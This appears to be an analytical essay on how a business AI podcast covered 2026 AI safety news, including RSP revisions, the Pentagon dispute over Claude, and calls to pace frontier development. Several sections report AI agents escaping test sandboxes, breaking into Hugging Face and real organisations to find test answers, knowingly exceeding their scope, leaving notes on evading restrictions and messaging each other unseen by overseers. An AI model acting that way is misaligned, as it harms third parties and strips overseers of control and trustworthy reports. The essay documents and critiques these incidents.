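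Reaching ASL-4 would have forced Anthropic to stop only if it lacked the safeguards. But Roetzer had identified the weakness in the promise, since Anthropic decided when it applied and stood to lose billions if it did. His claim that the companies' internal models were already too dangerous to release was much weaker, because he told listeners to "trust me" and offered no evidence.

The third main topic was how Roetzer had used AI to build a health score for SmarterX's customer accounts. He ended the segment by telling listeners to "forget the sci-fi stuff."

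### The February resignations

The resignations came next, as the first rapid-fire item, and took less than three and a half minutes. Kaput said that Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, had left OpenAI on the day it began testing adverts in ChatGPT. She had written in the New York Times that people tell ChatGPT deeply personal things, and that adverts could lead OpenAI to gradually erode their trust, as Facebook had done. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had published a letter saying "the world is in peril" and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Kaput called the letter "kind of vague." He also covered several co-founders leaving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and asked whether all these departures were connected or a coincidence.

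Roetzer said more people were leaving over safety and saying so publicly because it was getting harder for them to be heard or to get computing power at companies like OpenAI. He said others seemed to be questioning whether an AI company was the right place for them. He attributed the xAI exits to Musk's impatience with a late product.

Sorting the cases like this was sensible, because they had little in common beyond the date. Hitzig's complaint was about adverts and privacy, not about losing control of AI. But of the people Kaput named, only Sharma had led a safety team, and Roetzer never mentioned Anthropic in his answer. Earlier in the episode, Roetzer had said that the company couldn't risk admitting it had to stop training, and Sharma, a senior employee, was complaining of pressure there to set aside what mattered most. Kaput didn't make the connection either, and moved on to OpenAI's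 plans for a desktop device.

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month. The small group promoted the company's stated mission, to make sure AGI benefits everyone, among staff and the public. The hosts didn't mention the closure in episode 197, and SmarterX doesn't list it among the topics for episodes 198 or 200. Episode 198 was mostly about jobs, productivity and new products. Episode 199 was a question-and-answer session with a different co-host, Cathy McPhillips, and none of the fifteen questions in SmarterX's *The AI Show Episode 199* is about safety at AI companies.

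### Version 3.0

Twelve days after Roetzer said that Anthropic couldn't afford to stop, the company withdrew the promise that might have made it stop. Version 3.0 of the RSP, dated 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to hold back a model whenever it can't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic instead promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

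Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time. With AI advancing so fast and competitors "blazing ahead", he said, "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

One objection is that a promise to stop is only worth having if it applies even when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new wording, Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions hold, and the company never has to delay if it isn't in the lead. A promise to match competitors also lets those competitors set the minimum standard.

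Kaplan's reply has some merit. If only the most cautious company stops, the others still build the dangerous model, possibly with fewer safeguards. Roetzer had made much the same point in May 2024, when he called for common standards. But this is an argument for getting competitors or governments to accept the same limit. It was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway, but keeping the promise had since come to require a greater sacrifice.

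### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Listeners heard very little of this. On the day version 3.0 came out, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. The hosts led with that dispute when they recorded episode 200 in front of paying members on Monday 2 March. They spent almost 38 minutes on it, including less than two on the RSP. SmarterX's notes for the item had nearly fifty links, three of them about the RSP.

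Kaput opened by recounting the week for five minutes without mentioning the policy. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract, and Claude was the only frontier model cleared for the military's classified networks. The company refused to drop its two conditions: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, apparently with the same prohibitions. Kaput asked what deserved attention and what would happen next.

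Roetzer brought up the RSP as background and read out Time's account, including Kaplan's explanation. He summed up the change itself with "for whatever that's worth," but called it ironic that Anthropic was loosening its safety policy just before taking a stand on safety. He assumed the timing was no accident but gave no evidence.

He came back to it once, about seven minutes later, while explaining that Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle but thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for them yet. This blurred the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks from a model's abilities, with the dispute, which was about what one customer could do with a model Anthropic had already released. The company could give way on either and stand firm on the other, as it did that week.

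Roetzer tried to present the dispute fairly. He read out an argument by Palmer Luckey, co-founder of a company that makes autonomous weapons, that elected officials, not executives, should decide how the military uses technology. He also read a former Trump adviser's description of Hegseth's move as a "psychotic power grab." Roetzer predicted that the two sides would find a deal because the government needed Claude and some of Anthropic's investors were close to the administration.

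Kaput warned against a black-and-white reaction. He said autonomous weapons sound "super scary" but that the military had been developing them for years, which didn't make them good or bad. He seemed more disturbed by how suddenly the government had turned on an American company. Speaking as a customer, he said "you'd have to pry Claude from my cold dead hands," a quote the producers put at the start of the episode.

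Roetzer also expected the dispute to help Anthropic recruit. About 25 minutes after reading out the news that the company was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy, he said it was "already" the place to be for researchers who cared about safety.

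## April to December 2026: agents that escaped tests, and calls to slow down

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that it wouldn't release to the public. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held an emergency meeting with the heads of the biggest banks. Mythos was the first topic in episode 209 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, recorded on 13 April, and the hosts spent 26 minutes on it.

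Kaput said that in one test, Anthropic's previous model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did it 181 times. Anthropic was giving more than 40 companies early access so they could repair their software. Kaput said some people doubted that Mythos was as big a deal as Anthropic claimed, but that important people at big institutions seemed "pretty scared of this."

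Roetzer thought it was probably "under hyped", by which he meant the direction of AI and how unprepared everyone was, more than this one model. He then read out much of a thread by Sam Bowman, the Anthropic researcher whose post about Claude contacting regulators had troubled Roetzer a year earlier. Bowman wrote that Mythos misbehaved much less than any earlier model, but was hard to guard against when it did. One copy that wasn't supposed to have internet access had emailed Bowman while he was eating a sandwich in a park, which Roetzer called weird.

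He got two technical points wrong. He told listeners that the preview was less capable than the version that came out of training, but the passages he read out say only that early versions were less reliable. He also explained "reward hacking" as giving a model a thumbs up for a good answer, which is ordinary training. Reward hacking is when a model gets the thumbs up without doing what the developers wanted. Three months later, it was central to the biggest safety story the show had covered.

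Roetzer himself worried about the political effects of Mythos. He said that if the best models are too dangerous for the public and only Apple, Amazon and the banks get them, "we just centralized power."

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had inferred that the test answers might be there. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards in its public products.

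The hosts opened episode 226 with the story on 27 July and discussed it for twenty minutes, according to SmarterX's timestamps. Roetzer read out a Reuters report that OpenAI had taken at least a week to realise its own agent was responsible, and that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions. He imagined OpenAI's staff reading about the attack: "Oh shit, wait. It was our model."

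But he thought the week's most important story was a letter from Microsoft supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The break-in came first because it helped explain the argument over the letter.

To show listeners how the danger could affect them, Roetzer read out a post by Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies. A Claude agent had found a draft document in Lemkin's Google Drive and had his app changed to match it, without asking or telling him. Roetzer said "the threat is the same." Lemkin's agent and OpenAI's agents did all take steps nobody had foreseen to reach a goal. But Lemkin had connected his agent to the files and could disconnect it, whereas OpenAI's agents got access that nobody had given them. A business can avoid Lemkin's problem by being careful about permissions, but that would not stop an agent like OpenAI's from attacking it.

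Roetzer's advice was unusually cautious. He said SmarterX had been "overly cautious" with agents on purpose, and that companies racing to use them were taking "tremendous risks" that their boards might not understand. He thought companies could transform themselves with just AI assistants and staff training. SmarterX sells such training, so the advice suits its business, but it also matches what he did in 2025, when he told his chief operating officer to keep Claude away from anything sensitive.

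Kaput agreed. He called the average business professional "woefully unprepared" to understand how agents pursue goals, and said software companies were turning on agent features in tools people already used, "whether you like it or not."

### More rogue agents in episode 228

Episode 228 of The Artificial Intelligence Show opened with more break-ins, though Roetzer had hoped for something "super lighthearted" that week. He first gave the results of the listener poll about OpenAI's models. Just over half of the few dozen respondents trusted AI companies less than before, while 10% said OpenAI's openness had raised their trust.

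Kaput then reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into four accounts on other services. Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations appeared to have noticed at the time. Kaput asked "Just how bad is this problem?" and whether this was the beginning or the end of it.

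"It seems very much like the beginning," Roetzer replied. He explained that Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other, so models that had been told they had no internet access actually had it. He stressed Anthropic's finding that no model had pursued a goal of its own. The models had done the task they were given, mostly believing, wrongly, that their surroundings were fictional. Roetzer called this "real important" and contrasted it with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It gave him some peace of mind, though he added that it didn't rule out a model pursuing its own goal in the future.

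The finding does matter, since overstepping should be easier to catch than a hidden goal. But Anthropic hadn't caught these models for months.

Roetzer later read out a passage describing how Claude, early in one run, had reasoned that its plan would be "not okay" if the internet were real, and went ahead anyway. He retold this as the model telling itself that what it was doing was not okay, which leaves out the condition. Even with that condition, a careful person would have stopped to check whether the internet was real. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour fell "short of ideal", and Roetzer laughed at the "corporate speak." In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

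Roetzer thought the incidents showed how far agents had moved beyond the assistants most companies were still learning to use, since Claude had kept trying after repeated failures. He expected IT departments to be on higher alert because the models had exploited ordinary weaknesses that most companies probably have. He also expected Congress to ask AI companies harder questions.

He hopes to see the same persistence applied safely to ordinary work, which would be difficult. The persistence that would make an agent useful in an office also led Claude into somebody else's systems, and Anthropic failed to contain Claude despite having far more expertise than SmarterX's customers.

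Kaput said that "even under the best of circumstances," you can't predict how a model will go about reaching its goal. He worried that a model meant to defend a computer network might damage it by mistake, and said it "feels like playing with fire here a little bit." Roetzer agreed that the companies "obviously don't have a full grasp on the power of the things they're creating."

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

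The show next covered *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They said leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They also said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate a slowdown didn't exist.

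Kaput emphasised that the signatories were not "random fringe AI doomers." They included Amodei, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic both published messages of support. The show spent almost fifteen minutes on this letter, though it had not covered one from thirteen current and former employees two years earlier.

The signers wanted the ability to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Roetzer blurred this distinction when he said Altman was asking the government to slow automated AI research while OpenAI was openly pursuing it. "You're asking the government to save you from yourself," Roetzer said. In June, OpenAI had named an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals and said AI might be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028.

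In the passage he read out, OpenAI also explained why it wanted such a system. The company thought it would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. The Superalignment team had also planned to use AI this way in 2023. But an AI system that can do alignment research can probably help build more powerful models too, and a company under competitive pressure has to decide which work gets the computing power.

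### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Roetzer cited version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, released in early July, to explain why automated research mattered. By then the policy no longer required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell short, but it still listed abilities that would call for stronger precautions. One was automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic was focusing on AI research because rapid progress there could soon lead to all the other dangers.

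A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Roetzer gave as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic would check whether its models' overall abilities were improving twice as fast, and whether automation was plausibly a substantial cause, rather than more staff or computing power.

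Roetzer read the definition out, then paraphrased it. He said Anthropic has a baseline for how fast its models should improve without automated research, and is in "very dangerous" territory if they improve twice as fast. This is broadly right, but the definition also has a second baseline, the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The second baseline is harder to adjust after the fact because it is based on past progress rather than a forecast.

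He also made the test of causes sound stricter than it is. He said Anthropic first has to rule out explanations such as a doubled headcount, but under the wording he read out, it only has to be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. The threshold could therefore apply sooner than his listeners would think.

Replacing the whole research staff is a much stricter test than replacing one entry-level researcher, which was the subject of Anthropic's staff survey in February. Roetzer didn't compare the two.

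He concluded from all this that the 1,300 signers were seeing a trend that made them uncomfortable, and that they might lose confidence in their safeguards with the next model. He called this his interpretation, and it goes well beyond the evidence. The signers wrote only that their companies *could* be close to automating research, and most of those companies aren't bound by Anthropic's definition.

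### Why they don't just stop

Kaput then asked what he thought an ordinary listener would ask: if the companies are so worried, "why don't they stop?" He suggested that they see themselves in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. By that reasoning, if one company stopped, a Chinese or American competitor would take the lead and "the same thing" would happen anyway.

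Roetzer said yes. The companies think whoever first gets AI to speed up its own development will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. A company that had stopped would then have models too weak to protect it. He said they would point to the Hugging Face break-in as proof.

It's poor proof, because although the attackers got in, the defenders managed without the most powerful models. Roetzer had explained a week earlier that Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, then analysed it with a Chinese open-weight model after the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the work. The claim about an uncatchable lead is more serious, and it depends on how much automated research speeds up progress, which nobody knew.

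If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need an agreement and a way for each to check that the others are keeping it. This is roughly what the signers wanted help with. Such an agreement only works if each company would prefer everyone to stop, and a company that expects to win the race might not.

Roetzer also disputed the charge of regulatory capture, which is when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Critics suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were exaggerating the danger to hold back open-weight models. Roetzer said people who "just keep screaming regulatory capture" as the simple explanation were doing the industry a disservice, and that there was "too much evidence in the other direction."

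He didn't list that evidence, but Kaput's introduction included some of it. The chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab had signed, while his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article the same day arguing that the greatest risk was a few institutions controlling superintelligence. That signature is hard to explain as a plot by Meta's competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could still gain from the rules they asked for, so Roetzer was right only to reject regulatory capture as the *whole* explanation. Even if the companies did gain, their warnings could still be true.

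### Episode 230: "Hell yeah"

The next news episode of The Artificial Intelligence Show, episode 230, was released on 11 August and began with Google's change of AI leadership. Roetzer said they had considered leading with OpenAI's first detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, which two OpenAI staff had given at a security conference. Their discussion of it came second and took 27 minutes.

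Kaput reported that agents in separate tests had found a way to leave each other messages and share what they learned, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and projects, in 10 of its 122 test runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model.

People had been asking Roetzer whether he had expected this, and he said, "Hell yeah." He spent more than ten minutes on a 2023 Atlantic article in which Sutskever imagined AI systems working together like bees in a hive, with the power of a huge corporation. The article was a good choice, but it is easier to predict that agents will one day cooperate than to predict when, or that they will do it to cheat on a test.

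He then read out some of the agents' written reasoning. One had recorded that an action was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Roetzer called this "terrifying stuff." It also removes much of the reassurance he had found a week earlier, because Anthropic's models had mostly been mistaken about where they were, while this agent had correctly worked out that it was exceeding its instructions.

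He overstated things when he described the agents as "seemingly being self-aware." Agents can coordinate, and notice that others are coordinating, without anything like human self-awareness.

Roetzer called the incident an "inflection point" for the technology, the companies' sense of responsibility and governments. He said listeners who understood it could build things other people couldn't imagine, but would also see how disruptive AI was going to be and how little time there was to prepare. He half-joked that he would sometimes rather not know.

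Kaput returned to office agents and asked whether most leaders and employees were "even equipped to oversee these things in any meaningful way." Roetzer said no. He said companies would need agents to monitor other agents, and new jobs for the people in charge of them, and he hadn't met an executive who knew how to do it. In 2023, OpenAI had expected that people would need AI's help to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Kaput's question about such mundane agents suggests that ordinary businesses faced a version of the same problem.

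In the same episode's poll, 49% of listeners supported or leaned toward slowing frontier AI, and 52% opposed it or leaned against it. The percentages total 101% because of rounding.

### OpenAI slows down

Episode 230 also covered OpenAI's decision to delay Astra, its next major model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Two weeks earlier, Roetzer had said that the unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident was probably GPT-6. Kaput joked that the model "seems to have a name," then reported OpenAI's statement that Astra wasn't involved, adding "but who knows?"

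Roetzer took Altman's statement about the delay to mean that the government had asked or told OpenAI to wait. He gave no source, and Kaput had just said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plans.

OpenAI then went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this late stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The pause was the lead story in *The AI Show Episode 233*, recorded on 24 August. Kaput asked how big a deal it was, and Roetzer said it could be a really big one if other companies followed. He guessed that Anthropic was already doing something similar without announcing it.

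He was most concerned that the companies were only suppressing bad behaviour rather than removing it, so it could come back. He had made the same complaint about Claude Opus 4, saying Anthropic had "patched the abilities", and he now had much better evidence for it. But he got the timeline wrong. He said OpenAI's model had started misbehaving on 7 May and that the company found out about six weeks later, in mid-July. In episode 230, Kaput had given 7 May as the day testing began, and mid-July is about ten weeks after that.

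Roetzer thought the pause would have a "pretty minimal" effect on business users, since the models they already had were good enough for their work. He no longer expected much from Washington, which he thought was too preoccupied with data centres and jobs. He believed the companies would have to coordinate, and guessed they were "all spooked enough" to be talking privately.

He read out a comment by John Schulman, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Schulman had left OpenAI and was now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In 2024 Roetzer had heard Schulman talk about coordination and concluded that there was "no plan." Now Roetzer was relying on the same idea, and the companies still hadn't worked out the details.

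### The autumn departures

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he thought the two companies were not acting responsibly. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

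Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This makes him a more credible witness against the charge of regulatory capture than any chief executive who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It is hard to see what he stood to gain financially by exaggerating the danger, though he may still have been wrong about it.

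That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's version of Kaput's prisoner's dilemma, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern."

The Artificial Intelligence Show covered these events on 15 September in episode 239. In the show's episode list, the title begins with "Labs Agree to Pace AI" and continues with OpenAI's mathematics and the job market. The title doesn't mention Coxon, but the one-line summary begins with a researcher who "quit warning we can't control AI." A week later, episode 241 led with the politics of pacing, and its summary mentions six more rogue-agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed.

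By then the show's publicity had become much more alarming. SmarterX introduced an early September episode by describing agents that "covered their tracks" and sacrificed individual agents for the good of the swarm, and promised to explain why AI companies are deliberately building this capability.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. Episode 245 came out five days after the pause ended. Its title lists "OpenAI's Safety Crisis" after the company's annual developer event, and its one-line summary mentions only products.

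Then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company. He said in an interview that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The show had no regular news episode the week SmarterX held its conference. The following week, on 20 October, episode 247 covered his warning under its lead headline, "OpenAI's Mounting Safety Concerns." In May 2024, the show had placed the resignations of Sutskever and Leike third.

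The topics advertised for episode 248, released the following week, included Anthropic ("Dario Fights Back on Safety") and OpenAI's "monitoring blind spots." In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The title of episode 254, released six days later, begins with "Anthropic's Record IPO." Neither the title nor the summary mentions the statement, though the hosts may have discussed it.

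On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Episode 255 came out the next day, with headlines about Nvidia's chief executive, the Riemann hypothesis, businesses stuck on AI, and Google DeepMind's work on AI that improves itself.
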